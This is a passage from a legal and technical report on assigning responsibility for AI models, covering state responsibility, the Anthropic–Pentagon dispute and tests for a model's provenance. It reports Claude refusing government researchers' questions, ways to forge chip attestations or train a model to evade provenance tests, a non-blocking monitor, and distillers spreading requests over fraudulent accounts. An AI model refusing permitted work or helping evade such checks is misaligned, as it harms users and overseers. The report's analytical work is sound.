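The objection about the absent state would arise in almost any AI case of this kind. If a victim's country sued the United States for helping E, the judges would have to decide whether E's strikes were unlawful, and E's country might not accept the Court's jurisdiction. Supplier states can also limit which future cases can be brought against them. Marquardt (2026), in *Necessitated Negotiations*, describes how Germany responded to Nicaragua's suit by depositing a narrower acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction in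 October 2025.

### Three ways of supplying a model

In Nicaragua's case against Germany, German ministries had to approve the exports, so the approvals are Germany's own acts even though private companies sold the equipment. A sale of API access normally requires no such approval. If A sells E access directly, the sale is A's act, and Article 16 does not apply to the United States unless American officials took part.

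Export controls can change a state's responsibility for how a model is used abroad. While the Commerce Department's order of June 2026 was in force, Anthropic needed a licence to serve any foreign customer. If officials had licensed service to a foreign army that they knew was using the model to plan unlawful attacks, the licence would have been an act of the United States that might count as aid. A government that controls access to a model can therefore do more to prevent misuse, but it also becomes responsible for what it approves.

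| How E gets M | Whose act the supply is | When the United States is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| The US military hosts M and gives E access | United States | If officials know that E is using M for unlawful attacks and keep helping |
| A sells E access with a government licence | A makes the sale; the United States grants the licence | If officials approve the sale with that knowledge |
| A sells E access without needing a licence | A | If the government fails in its duty to supervise A |
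| A publishes the weights and E downloads them | A | If that duty applies to publication, which is disputed |

In every row, E's country is responsible for the strikes themselves, and American responsibility is additional. If a government laboratory published the weights, publishing them would be a state act, but the laboratory would be unlikely to know of any particular crime the model would assist.

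### Military AI and the human decision

Boutin thinks a problem remains when an army uses AI, even though Article 4 seems to settle who is responsible. The Commission's articles presuppose that somebody acted or failed to act. If a system selects a target and fires by itself, it may be hard to identify an act by the human operator that caused the breach.

Boutin looks for the decision that mattered. If a soldier uses image recognition while also watching the scene, the relevant conduct is the soldier's own. If an air-defence system fires automatically, it is the decision to activate the system and the limits that commanders set. If software recommends targets, the answer depends on whether the operator could really assess the recommendation. If the software worked too fast or too opaquely for that, the relevant decision was the decision to adopt it. Boutin also considers treating a highly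 autonomous future system as an agent of the state under Article 8, but is wary because this implies that the machine is an independent actor.

Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026) reach the same result more directly in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*. They argue that if a military cyber command fields a system, whatever the system does is the state's conduct under Article 4, whether a person or a machine chose the particular action. Their approach is easier to apply because nobody has to reconstruct what an operator understood, but Boutin's is more useful for finding out what went wrong. In E's case, both lead to the officers who chose to rely on M.

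Boutin also argues that a state can breach its obligations before anybody is hurt. It must check whether a new weapon could be used lawfully, and when it buys AI from others it must test the product and ask the supplier how it was made. "Wilful blindness is not an excuse", Boutin writes, so E's country could not defend itself by saying that A had published too little about M's training. Boutin also considers a state that gives an ally software that suggests targets, which the ally is supposed to verify. If the ally stops checking them and the same mistakes recur, the supplier state may become responsible once it is aware of the pattern.

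### Three levels of attribution

*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, October 2026) restates a proposal to divide attribution of autonomous cyberattacks into three findings at different levels. A finding at one level does not imply a finding at another.

- **Technical:** forensic evidence shows that a system under a state's effective control carried out the attack.
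- **Operational:** a deployment record shows which unit or commander configured and activated the system.
- **Command:** the commander who authorised it knew or should have known what kind of acts it would commit, and did not take reasonable steps to prevent unlawful use.

The 2017 NotPetya malware shows why Malik and colleagues separate the levels. They consider the technical finding against Russia settled, because a US indictment of six Russian military intelligence officers linked the malware to earlier Russian operations through reused code and infrastructure. There is no public record of who authorised the malware to spread beyond Ukraine, so the other two levels remain open. For Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, they find strong technical evidence of American and Israeli origin but no public record of authorisation.

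The division is useful for AI because it separates the identity of a system from the identity of its user. An investigator who traced a cyberattack to M would learn something about A, but the technical test concerns who controlled the system, and anybody could have downloaded M. The operational test would then point to E if E's deployment orders became public.

That condition is a weakness because a state can avoid an operational finding by keeping its orders secret. Existing law can hold a state responsible for what its army did without such a document. The command level also belongs to a different branch of law, because it concerns a commander's personal criminal liability. Malik and colleagues concede that an international tribunal has held that knowing of a mere risk is not enough, although the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court sets a broader standard for military commanders.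 None of the levels covers a supplier who neither deployed nor commanded the system.

One proposed remedy for secrecy is a duty to notify a parliamentary oversight body within 72 hours of authorising certain offensive systems. Its proponents examined six such bodies and concluded that at most one, the American congressional intelligence committees, could lawfully receive such a notice today. Most of the others have access to secret material but may not review operations in progress.

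### What Meta and Anthropic could still do

In November 2024 journalists reported that Chinese researchers, some from the army's Academy of Military Science, had built a military chatbot called ChatBIT on Meta's open-weight model Llama 2. Their paper described fine-tuning the model to gather and process intelligence. Meta's terms prohibited military use. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites the episode as evidence that such terms are hard to enforce.

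Meta called the use unauthorised, but it could do little else. It had no customer account to close, and it would have had to sue Chinese military researchers. If the Chinese army used ChatBIT unlawfully, China would be responsible under Article 4. The fact that an American company published Llama would not make the United States responsible under Article 16, since no American official supplied it to the army. The reports described research, but did not show that the army had used the chatbot in operations.

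Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense concerned Claude, a closed model. The department has used a version called Claude Gov since March 2025 through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Defence contractors also build Claude into products they sell to the government. The partners accepted terms that allowed intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

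In autumn 2025 the department demanded that Anthropic permit "all lawful uses", but the company refused to drop those two limits. At the end of February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then designated the company a supply-chain risk, which let the department exclude it from military contracts.

According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the department used the model. Claude Gov had a monitor that scored requests for risk, but Anthropic could not see the scores, and the monitor could not block anything, unlike the safeguards on Anthropic's commercial service.

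According to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian newspaper report relaying Al Jazeera, the military also used Claude, reportedly through the defence contractor Palantir, in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. If the military did use it through Palantir, the limits bound the military only through Palantir's agreement with Anthropic, and Anthropic would have had to ask what had happened.

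In August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the designation and the wider ban were unlawful retaliation against a critic. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could access a deployed model, and conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than other opaque AI models. But on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different statute by two votes to one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

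The judges also relied on an occasion when Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at a government agency. According to Judge Lin's order, the agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the department feared deaths if a model refused to cooperate during an operation.

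The two rulings rest on different statutes and disagree about why the government acted. Judge Lin found that the government was retaliating for Anthropic's criticism, whereas Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the appeals court saw no connection with Anthropic's public advocacy and attributed the order to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term. Neither ruling depended on Anthropic being able to intervene in a deployed model. Anthropic could not stop a particular operation, but it had already influenced every operation that used Claude by training the model to refuse some requests. This influence lasts only while the customer keeps using the model as supplied. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports that the department has now stopped using Anthropic's products, so Anthropic has lost this customer, though it kept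 its limits. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed this on 18 November.

Neither company's terms affect which state is responsible. The United States is responsible for what its forces do with Claude, whether or not a use breaches Anthropic's contract. Lack of oversight matters more when a state supplies an ally, because Article 16 requires knowledge. If American officials gave E a version of M that sent no information back, they would be less likely to have that knowledge. The requirement therefore gives suppliers a reason not to find out how recipients use what they supply.

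### Whether due diligence reaches open release

A state can breach its duty of due diligence without taking part in the harm. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the ICJ held Albania responsible after mines in its waters damaged British warships, because Albania must have known about the mines and gave no warning. A state may not knowingly let others use its territory for acts that violate another state's rights. Human rights treaties also require governments to take reasonable steps to prevent abuses by private companies. A state that makes a reasonable effort has done its duty even if the effort fails.

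Governments disagree about whether the *Corfu Channel* duty binds them in cyberspace. France, Germany and the Netherlands have said it does, while Britain and Israel have doubted that it has become binding there. UN expert groups have listed a similar duty only as a voluntary norm. Even governments that accept the duty have not agreed that it covers publishing a model.

The case for covering publication is that A is within American jurisdiction when it uploads M, and nobody can withdraw the file afterwards. A duty to prevent harm would mean little if it began only once prevention was impossible. Boutin argues that states must regulate private AI companies from the design stage, including those that do no military work, and that a company's international business does not excuse a state from regulating it.

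The case against is that *Corfu Channel* concerned a known danger in a particular place. When A publishes M, American officials do not know that E will misuse it, and E may run it entirely at home. Most downloaders will do nothing wrong, and publishing useful information is normally lawful. The human rights argument also has difficulties because E's victims are outside the United States, which has long denied that its main human rights treaty applies beyond its territory.

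The objection about knowledge is strong against a duty to prevent E's particular strikes, but weaker against a duty to test a very capable model before release. The government could test whether the model would help with something like a large cyberattack without predicting who will download it. It is unclear how much testing would be reasonable, since Özcan and colleagues found no commonly accepted standard for when a developer should release such a model openly. The EU requires providers to assess models with systemic risk, open or closed, while the White House's voluntary testing framework reportedly excludes open-weight models.

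The duty applies more clearly to Singapore. C's machines there process E's requests, so E is using Singapore's territory in roughly the sense of *Corfu Channel*. If another government showed Singapore that C was helping E choose unlawful targets, Singapore would have the necessary knowledge and could order C to close the account. Doing so would satisfy due diligence, even though E could then download M and run it on its own machines.

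## Proving which model is running and who made it

Somebody would have to show that E is C's customer and that C's service is choosing the targets before Singapore could be expected to make C close E's account. Other rules depend on similar facts. A is answerable in Europe for the model D used only if that model was M or came from it, and B can rely on the one-third indicator only if its version started from M. The facts an examiner can establish depend on whether they can see the weights, the machines, the answers or the host's records.

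### Matching a file exactly

A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single digit of the file gives a completely different one. If A publishes M's hash, anyone with a copy of the weights can calculate its hash and check whether the two match. For the hash functions in common use, nobody has publicly shown how to make a different file with the same hash, so a match is very strong evidence that the copy is identical to M.

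A digital signature proves who vouched for a model file. A company signs the file's hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the public key the company has announced. This doesn't prove that the company trained the model, because it could have downloaded another company's model and signed it unchanged.

*Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) points out that exact matching fails as soon as the weights change. Fine-tuning changes them, and so does quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer digits so that the model can run on cheaper machines. If C quantises B's version before hosting it, the hash will match neither A's file nor B's, even though C has not trained anything.

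B could get around this by signing its own version along with a statement that it started from the file with M's hash. Every company in an honest supply chain could do the same. But the statement is only as reliable as B, and a company that wants to hide where its model came from will not sign one.

### Testing descent from the weights

An examiner who has the weights of both models can still look for signs of a shared origin. Training starts from random numbers, and a model keeps traces of them through extensive further training. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses these traces to test whether the evidence rules out the innocent explanation, called the null hypothesis, that two models started from separate random numbers.

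One simple test of whether two models share an origin relies on the fact that a model's hidden units, which each compute one number, can be reordered without changing its answers. A fine-tuned copy keeps its parent's order, while models with separate origins would share an order only by chance. The examiner measures how close the two sets of weights are, then shuffles one model's units 99 times and measures again after each shuffle. If the original pair is closer than all 99 shuffled ones, the probability of that happening by chance, called the p-value, is 1 in 100.

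Zhu and colleagues compared all 210 pairs of 21 public models that shared a design. The faster versions of their test gave tiny p-values for all 69 related pairs, some too small for a computer to represent. One of the models, Llemma, was built by training Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens, 37.5% of the number used to train Llama 2 itself. Measured in compute, that much further training would probably exceed the European Commission's one-third indicator. The test could therefore prove that B's version came from M even if B had done enough training to become its provider.

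The researchers also trained two models on the same data with the same method, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. The tests did not wrongly flag them as related. The researchers also confirmed that Miqu, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, descended from Llama 2, as Mistral's chief executive had already acknowledged.

Someone could defeat the simple test by rearranging the model's internals without affecting its answers. Zhu and colleagues built a more robust version that compares how the units behave. It also works on models of different shapes, and it identified the layers of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta had reused in the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. It has no proven error rate, although its results on 141 unrelated pairs looked close to what chance would predict.

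Thakur and Khoury have a faster test that also resists rearrangement. It separated related from unrelated models perfectly on two benchmarks of small models, and it correctly classified ten public models of the Llama 2 design, three as related and seven as unrelated. But the examiner has to calibrate the test on unrelated models of the same shape, and with *n* of them the lowest possible p-value is 1/(*n* + 1). Seven unrelated models therefore can't support a false-alarm rate below one in eight. For a model as large as M, there may be no unrelated models of the same shape.

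The test is also symmetric, so it shows that two models share ancestry but not which is the parent. A would need other evidence, such as a dated hash of M, to prove that it had its model first.

### Pangu and Qwen

These difficulties matter in a 2025 dispute over Pangu Pro MoE, a model that Huawei trained on its own chips and presented as its own. In July, just after Huawei published the weights, Yoon and colleagues reported evidence that it had built the model from Qwen 2.5 14B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) cites that work as one reason to want tests with known error rates.

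Yoon and colleagues measured how widely a model's attention parameters, the weights that determine which earlier words it draws on, vary in each layer. Pangu's pattern across layers was very close to Qwen's. Huawei's AI laboratory denied having made Pangu by further training another company's model, and said it had followed the licences of the open-source code it used.

A resemblance between two models suggests that they are related, but how strongly depends on how often unrelated models resemble each other as closely. Thakur and Khoury found a strong regularity in the weights of six families of language models. A test based on that regularity alone was worse than guessing at recognising related models, because well-trained models share it whatever their origin. The researchers could detect descent only from what remained after subtracting the shared part.

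Since both companies had published their weights, anyone could have run a stricter test. Pangu and Qwen differ in design, which rules out Thakur and Khoury's method but not the more robust one from Zhu and colleagues. No court or neutral examiner appears to have settled the dispute. Qwen's licence allowed Huawei to build on the model if it kept the required notices, so the argument was mainly about credit and Huawei's claim that it had trained Pangu itself.

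### Asking the hardware

D cannot calculate the hash of a file that stays on C's machines, but some AI chips could provide it through a process called attestation. These chips can run a model in a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of memory that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. When the model loads, the system calculates a hash of the code and weights, and the chip signs it with its own secret key. D checks the signature against the manufacturer's public key and learns which file is running without seeing the weights.

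Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggested using reports signed by a chip to show that the model a government tested is the one a company later deploys. They expected basic versions to be available soon, but doubted that existing chips could withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. A state that extracted a chip's secret key could forge that chip's reports.

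Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, are hopeful about verification in the long run. Some of the necessary chip features are already common because they help with ordinary security. Using them to verify an agreement between rival states still involves unsolved technical problems, including how to trust chips that the other side may have designed or made, and states might have to replace insecure chips. They also consider devices that intercept traffic between chips, and sensors that measure power use so that inspectors can check whether the declared work accounts for it. They conclude that a determined state could probably get round both the chips and the external devices until research advances. Interviews with staff and protection for whistleblowers need much less preparation.

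Proving which model is running is easier under a contract between C and D than under a treaty, because C is unlikely to spend as much as a government would on breaking into its own chips. An attestation attached to each answer could therefore be good evidence of which version advised D's doctors. Identifying who made that version would still require B's signed statement or a descent test.

For E, attestation would do much less. It covers only the machines that take part, so C could attest to the model on one machine and serve E from another. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to operations that use thousands of chips for several months, but an army might need only a few machines to run a downloaded copy.

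### Testing descent from the answers

Often an outsider can only send questions and read the replies. Suppose A suspects that C's service runs on a descendant of M, and C won't confirm it. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) presents a test for this situation, which relies on fine-tuning usually leaving most of a model's behavior unchanged.

1. **Controls.** A chooses, say, ten models that resemble M in purpose and ability but cannot be ancestors of C's model.
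2. **Null hypothesis.** For each control, the hypothesis is that C's model agrees with M no more often than it agrees with that control.
3. **Sample.** A sends 3,000 short random prompts to C's model, to M and to all ten controls, and keeps only the first token of each reply. The prompts must be hard to complete. "To be or not to" is useless because almost any model will continue with "be".
4. **Comparison.** A counts how often C's model gave the same token as M, and how often it gave the same token as each control. A standard calculation, the z-test, turns each difference into a p-value.
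5. **Decision.** A concludes that C's model descends from M only if it can reject the null hypothesis for every control. Ten comparisons offer ten chances of a fluke, so A tightens the thresholds to keep the overall risk at 5%. The smallest p-value must be no more than 0.5%, the next no more than 0.56%, and so on up to 5% for the largest.

Suppose C's model agrees with M on 1,500 prompts and with the closest control on 1,380. The p-value for that control is about 0.001, and the p-values for the other controls are smaller still, so A can conclude that C's model descends from M. If the closest control had agreed on 1,470 prompts, the p-value would be about 0.22 and the test would fail. The models could still be related, but A would have too little evidence to show it.

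The controls are necessary because there is no fixed level of agreement above which two models should be suspected of being related. Nikolić and colleagues found that the two most similar pre-trained models in one of their collections gave the same first token 64% of the time.

They tried the test on more than 600 public models without naming a suspected parent. Precision, the share of reported matches that were correct, was 90% to 95%. Recall, the share of real descendants that the test identified, was 80% to 90%. When they named one suspected parent in advance, precision rose to nearly 100%. Using more prompts improved recall but lowered precision, because a large sample also picks up weak resemblances unrelated to descent.

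The choice of controls had a much larger effect. With only four controls, picked at random, precision fell to 55% in one collection and below 10% in the other, which had more specialised models. A medical model may look like M's descendant because none of the controls was trained on medical data. In M's case, the test is also likely to miss a real descendant, because the available controls may have learned from M or from the same sources and would then agree with C's model nearly as often as M does.

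In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) look for 40 multiple-choice questions on which the original model reliably picks a wrong answer that an unrelated model rarely picks, then check whether the suspect model makes the same mistakes. Scholars trace copies of old manuscripts in a similar way, by the errors scribes copied.

Zhang and colleagues compared the tests on 770 pairs drawn from 56 public models, setting each test to wrongly flag 1% of unrelated pairs as related. Stemma identified 87.8% of the related pairs, and the 2025 test identified 19.4%. Much of that gap came from prompt format, because some models received plain text and others a chat layout. When every model received plain text, Stemma identified 89.8% and the best of the older methods 81.6%. Stemma also worked when a host like C added its own instructions or let the model look up documents.

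Neither test has been shown to work on a model like M. The models in the 2025 study had at most 4 billion parameters, and those in the 2026 study had at most 14 billion. Both studies also assumed that nobody was trying to evade the test. A company that knew which questions to expect could train its model to answer them differently, and Zhang and colleagues took most of their questions from a single public set.

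### What the error rates mean in practice

The chance that an accusation is right depends on the share of examined models that really are descendants, as well as on the test's error rates. A 1% false-alarm rate therefore doesn't make an accusation 99% likely to be right. The table uses Stemma's rates, with 87.8% of descendants caught and 1% of other models wrongly flagged.

| Share of tested models that really descend from M | Chance that an accused model is a descendant |
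|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 47% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% |

A court is usually near the top of the table, because by the time A sues C there will be other reasons for suspicion, such as a former employee's account or C's unexplained progress. A positive test then adds a great deal. An inspector who runs the same test on everything in a public repository is near the bottom. With 900,000 models, a 1% false positive rate would produce about 9,000 false accusations. The inspector could still use the test to decide which companies to ask for their weights, since tests on weights are much more reliable.

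The benchmark is also too small to support very low error rates. It had 672 unrelated pairs, and 1% of them is about seven, so a court could not use it to establish a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000. Zhang and colleagues say that nobody should base attribution or enforcement on Stemma's scores alone.

Testing many possible parents raises the risk of a false accusation. If an examiner compares one model with 50 unrelated candidates, and each comparison has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of accusing at least one is 92%. Qiu and colleagues avoid this by judging all the candidates together. Their procedure tests whether any candidate is unusually close to the suspect model, removes the closest one and tests again, until no candidate stands out. In trials with two real ancestors among 50 candidates, it identified both 96% of the time and named 2.1 models on average.

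They also propose a "non-infringement score" that an accused company could use in its defence. This is the p-value for the hypothesis that all the candidates are equally close to the company's model. It averaged above 0.85 for models with no ancestor among the candidates and close to zero for the rest. A court should treat a high score carefully, since it shows only that no candidate stood out, and the true parent may not have been on the list. A low score could also be misleading, since an unrelated candidate may be closer than the others because it was trained on similar data.

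### Planted fingerprints

A developer can prepare for a dispute before it releases a model. *One Sequence Is Enough* (2026) describes one method, in which the developer fine-tunes the model to give a preset reply to a secret prompt. If another company's service later gives that reply, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

The method works only for models that A marked before release, and further training may remove the mark. Thakur and Khoury cite a 2022 review by Lukas and colleagues in which no marking scheme reliably survived both fine-tuning and pruning (deleting some of the weights). Once A uses a secret prompt in public, anyone who sees it could also train an unrelated model to give the same reply and falsely implicate A. A could guard against this by giving several unused prompts to a neutral party before release.

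D may simply want to know whether C is still running the version that the hospital tested. *One Sequence Is Enough* describes a method by Gao and colleagues that sends the same requests to the service and a reference copy, then compares the spread of their answers. Because it needs a reference copy, the method would work for an open-weight model such as M, but for a closed model only if its developer cooperated.

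### What the host's records can add

All of these tests concern models, so none could show that E was the customer who asked for targets. To show that, an examiner needs C's records of who opened the account, who paid, which network addresses the requests came from, and what the requests and answers were.

If C passes requests on to A's servers, A's logs contain the requests but list C as the customer. E's name, or the name of a company E used to sign up, is in C's records. An investigator in Singapore might get C's records by court order and then need American help to get A's.

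Good records would also help D's patient. If C logged the model's hash with each answer, an expert could ask the same version the hospital's question again. The answer might still differ, because models usually generate text partly at random and large groups of chips introduce small variations. Baker and colleagues outline ways to control these variations so that an inspector can repeat a calculation exactly.

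The main weakness of logs is that the company keeping them may be the one under suspicion. C could regularly give an outsider a hash of its logs, which would expose any later change, though not an entry that was false from the start. Hospitals also have good reason to insist that a host delete patients' data quickly, so C may have properly deleted a log that a patient needs two years later.

### Why distillation is harder to prove

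A distilled model inherits none of its teacher's weights, so the hashes will not match. Zhu and colleagues and Thakur and Khoury both designed their weight tests to treat such a model as unrelated to its teacher. The law likewise treats the distiller as the maker of a new model. But a laboratory that wants to enforce its terms of service against a distiller needs other evidence.

The probabilities a model assigns to other models' answers can be evidence of which one it was distilled from. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes answers from several possible teachers and measures how probable they are under the suspect model and under an earlier version of it. The method identifies the teacher as the candidate whose answers gained the most probability between the two versions. One author works at OpenAI, which has accused another company of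 distillation.

When the real teacher was among the candidates, the method identified it for all 19 models that the researchers had distilled themselves, and for seven public models that had learned from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that writes out its reasoning. It was much worse at deciding whether any candidate was the teacher. Its accuracy was 83% when the researchers had calibrated the test on that teacher and 61% when they had not, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers removed the real teacher from the list, the test wrongly named another model in 5 of 19 trials with teachers not used for calibration.

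The method is also hard to use in a real dispute because the examiner needs a suitable earlier version of the suspect model, which its maker may never have released, and access to the teacher's reasoning. When Rawat and colleagues used only R1's final answers, they could not identify R1 as the teacher of any of the public models. A laboratory that hides its model's reasoning, partly to make distillation harder, therefore also makes distillation harder to prove.

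*Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that does not need the earlier version. It compares grammatical patterns, such as short runs of nouns, verbs and adjectives, in the replies of the suspect and the possible teachers. On each of four sets of prompts, the method identified DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher of all twelve models that other groups had trained further after distillation, and of neither of the two original models that had never learned from it. All twelve had the same teacher, so it is unclear how well the method would work for other teachers. The method can also return no match, which Jang and colleagues stress does not rule out distillation.

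In practice, laboratories have relied on their logs. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of "industrial-scale campaigns" to copy Claude's abilities. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee the same month that DeepSeek employees had found ways round OpenAI's access restrictions to collect its models' output.

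Anthropic accepts that distillation is legitimate and that laboratories routinely use it on their own models. It complains that the companies it accused broke its terms of service and its ban on use from certain regions. To prove that, it has to show who was behind the accounts. According to Rawat and colleagues, laboratories mostly work this out from request metadata, network addresses and signs of shared infrastructure. Outsiders cannot check the result without the logs, and Anthropic competes with the companies.

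The figures average roughly 670 exchanges per account, which a busy ordinary customer could easily reach. *Watermark Basins* (2026) points out that distillers spread their requests over many accounts and resellers so that no single stream looks like copying. If a distiller bought access to M through C, A would see only C's traffic, and C might see nothing unusual.

Even complete logs would prove only that a company collected the answers, not that it trained a model on them. *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference* (2026) describes a way to test for the training. The teacher model's owner gives an auditor the logged questions that it attributes to the suspect model's maker. The auditor puts them to the teacher, checks whether the suspect model shows signs of having trained on the answers, and returns a yes or no with a p-value. The auditor still relies on the owner to have attributed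 the questions correctly, and would want some assurance that the logs are genuine.

Traces of one model can also pass through several companies. Cursor built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, a model made by Moonshot. If Anthropic is right, and if Moonshot used Claude's answers to train Kimi K2.5, which would need separate proof, then Composer 2 learned from Claude even if Cursor never asked Claude a question. The results of Jang and colleagues suggest that traces of Claude's style might have survived Cursor's training. An examiner who found them could not tell from Composer 2's answers alone whether Cursor or Moonshot had done the copying.

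## Proposed criteria for assigning a system to its developer

Even with complete evidence, including proof that C's service runs on M, an investigator would need a rule for assigning responsibility, because A trained M, B altered it, C runs it and D uses it. Existing laws and proposals use five tests, alone or combined: who trained the model, who controls it, who altered it and by how much, whose name it carries, and who could foresee how people would use it.

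### The case for each test

The origin test makes the developer responsible because it trained the model. It works best for facts that training fixes permanently. If the developer trained the model on pirated books, nobody who receives the model later can undo that, and only the developer has the records. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) points to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary text that helps providers comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign it keep their duties whether they build the model into their own products or supply it to another company under a contract.

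A also had the last chance to check M before strangers could copy it. According to Özcan and colleagues, the Code steers developers towards safeguards before release because open-weight models are so hard to monitor afterwards. Space law gives origin the most weight, since a launching State stays liable for a satellite even after selling it. The drawback of relying on origin is that A may have to answer for years of conduct by people it has never heard of.

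Buytaert (2026) argues in *Responsibility follows control* that responsibility should fall on whoever controlled the choice that made the harm possible. Buytaert founded Drupal, open-source software for running websites, and firmly supports open weights. The Drupal project is not responsible for a fraudulent site someone builds with its code. But it controls how it handles a security flaw, so it has to prepare a fix in private and then tell site owners to upgrade.

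Buytaert would make AI developers responsible for testing and release decisions, and repositories for information about a file's origin and integrity. Companies that build products would be responsible for what data and tools the model can reach and which actions need a person's approval, and users for deliberate misuse. Buytaert once wanted a regulator that approved software as the US Food and Drug Administration approves drugs, but now prefers the way governments regulate driving, where manufacturers certify cars, drivers need licences, and in many American states a bar can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who then hurts someone.

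This version of the test depends on what counts as control. If control means the power to intervene now, A has almost none over M after publishing it. Buytaert also counts the decision to publish, which A did control, and so would hold A responsible for that decision. Buytaert accepts that for a model that made mass-casualty harm much easier, release could be the last moment at which anyone had meaningful control. A government could then block publication, but only if blocking would reduce the danger rather than move it to another country. By July 2026, Buytaert had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model was that dangerous, but expected that one eventually would be.

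Under the contribution test, each company is responsible for what it added. The European Commission's one-third rule is a version of this test with a high threshold. Williams and colleagues start from a much wider category, counting anyone who modifies another developer's model as a downstream developer, from the makers of the medical model Meditron to individuals working alone. The argument for the test is that B chose its own data and could test the result, whereas A had no chance to examine either. But contributions are hard to measure. B supplied about a fifth of the compute behind its version of M, but that figure is little help in determining whether B's work caused the wrong answer that harmed D's patient.

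The name test comes from product law and is part of the EU's rules on AI providers and on defective products. Patients and inspectors can read a label without investigating a supply chain, and a company that sells a model as its own invites people to rely on it. The name test would have identified Cursor as responsible for Composer 2 from the first day, before outsiders knew that it was built on Moonshot's model.

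The knowledge test assigns each company duties that match what it can find out. BSA's *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain* (2026) divides companies into developers, integrators and deployers, using "deployer" in the European sense. Developers know how they built a model but usually not how customers use it. Integrators, which build the model into an application and may fine-tune it, know what they changed. Deployers know what they use the tool for and receive the complaints. BSA compares this to privacy law, which sets different duties for the company that decides why to process personal data and the company that processes it on instructions.

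BSA represents software companies, many of which would have fewer duties under this division than under a rule that made the seller responsible for everything. Its argument is still good, because a law that requires a company to report facts it cannot discover achieves nothing. But BSA's account also reveals a gap, because recognizing the danger may require combining what A, B and D each know. If nobody has to pass information along the chain, each company can do everything its role requires and still miss the problem.

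### Four ways a model can change hands

The results of the five tests depend on how M reached its user. In the table, D is always the user and can always stop using M, so the control row lists only the other parties.

- **API access:** B fine-tunes M on A's machines, and C resells access under its own brand.
- **Private copy:** A delivers M to C, which runs it unaltered under its own brand.
- **Open release:** B downloads M and fine-tunes it, and C hosts the result under B's name.
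- **Stolen weights:** a thief takes M before A has released it, removes the safeguards and sells access anonymously.

| Test | API access | Private copy | Open release | Stolen weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | A | A | A | A |
| Control (now) | A; C for its own customers | C; A only through the contract | C for its own service; nobody for every copy | Thief |
| Contribution | A; B for its fine-tuning | A | A; B for its fine-tuning | A, almost entirely |
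| Name | C | C | B | Nobody |
| Knowledge | D and C; A if it reads the requests | D and C; A for general risks | D; B for its changes; A for general risks | Thief; A if it knew its security was weak |

The tests give the most similar results for API access, where only the name test does not make A responsible. If A sold M to D directly under its own name and read the requests, A would be responsible under all five tests. Most of the differences between the tests therefore arise when several companies divide work that one company used to do.

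Theft is the worst case for three of the tests. Under the origin test, A is responsible even though it was the victim, a result the catastrophic harm bill discussed earlier would also allow. The contribution test also assigns the system to A if it measures compute, because removing safeguards takes so little that A used nearly all of the total. If it measured how much more dangerous the model became, the thief would be responsible, but somebody would have to test for that. The name test identifies nobody, or identifies A if the thief advertises the model as M. The control and knowledge tests both correctly identify the thief, though the police may never find them.

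Open release is the hardest case for a control test that considers only present powers. A could escape most of its duties by publishing M, while a rival that kept its weights and could still stop misuse would have all of them. Companies would then have a reason to give up the power to stop misuse, although they would also lose sales. Including the release decision in the test, as Buytaert does, removes this incentive but makes the control test much more like the origin test. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats responsibility for harmful changes after release as an open question. It keeps the developer's internal controls as the foundation but asks for equivalent processes at downstream companies.

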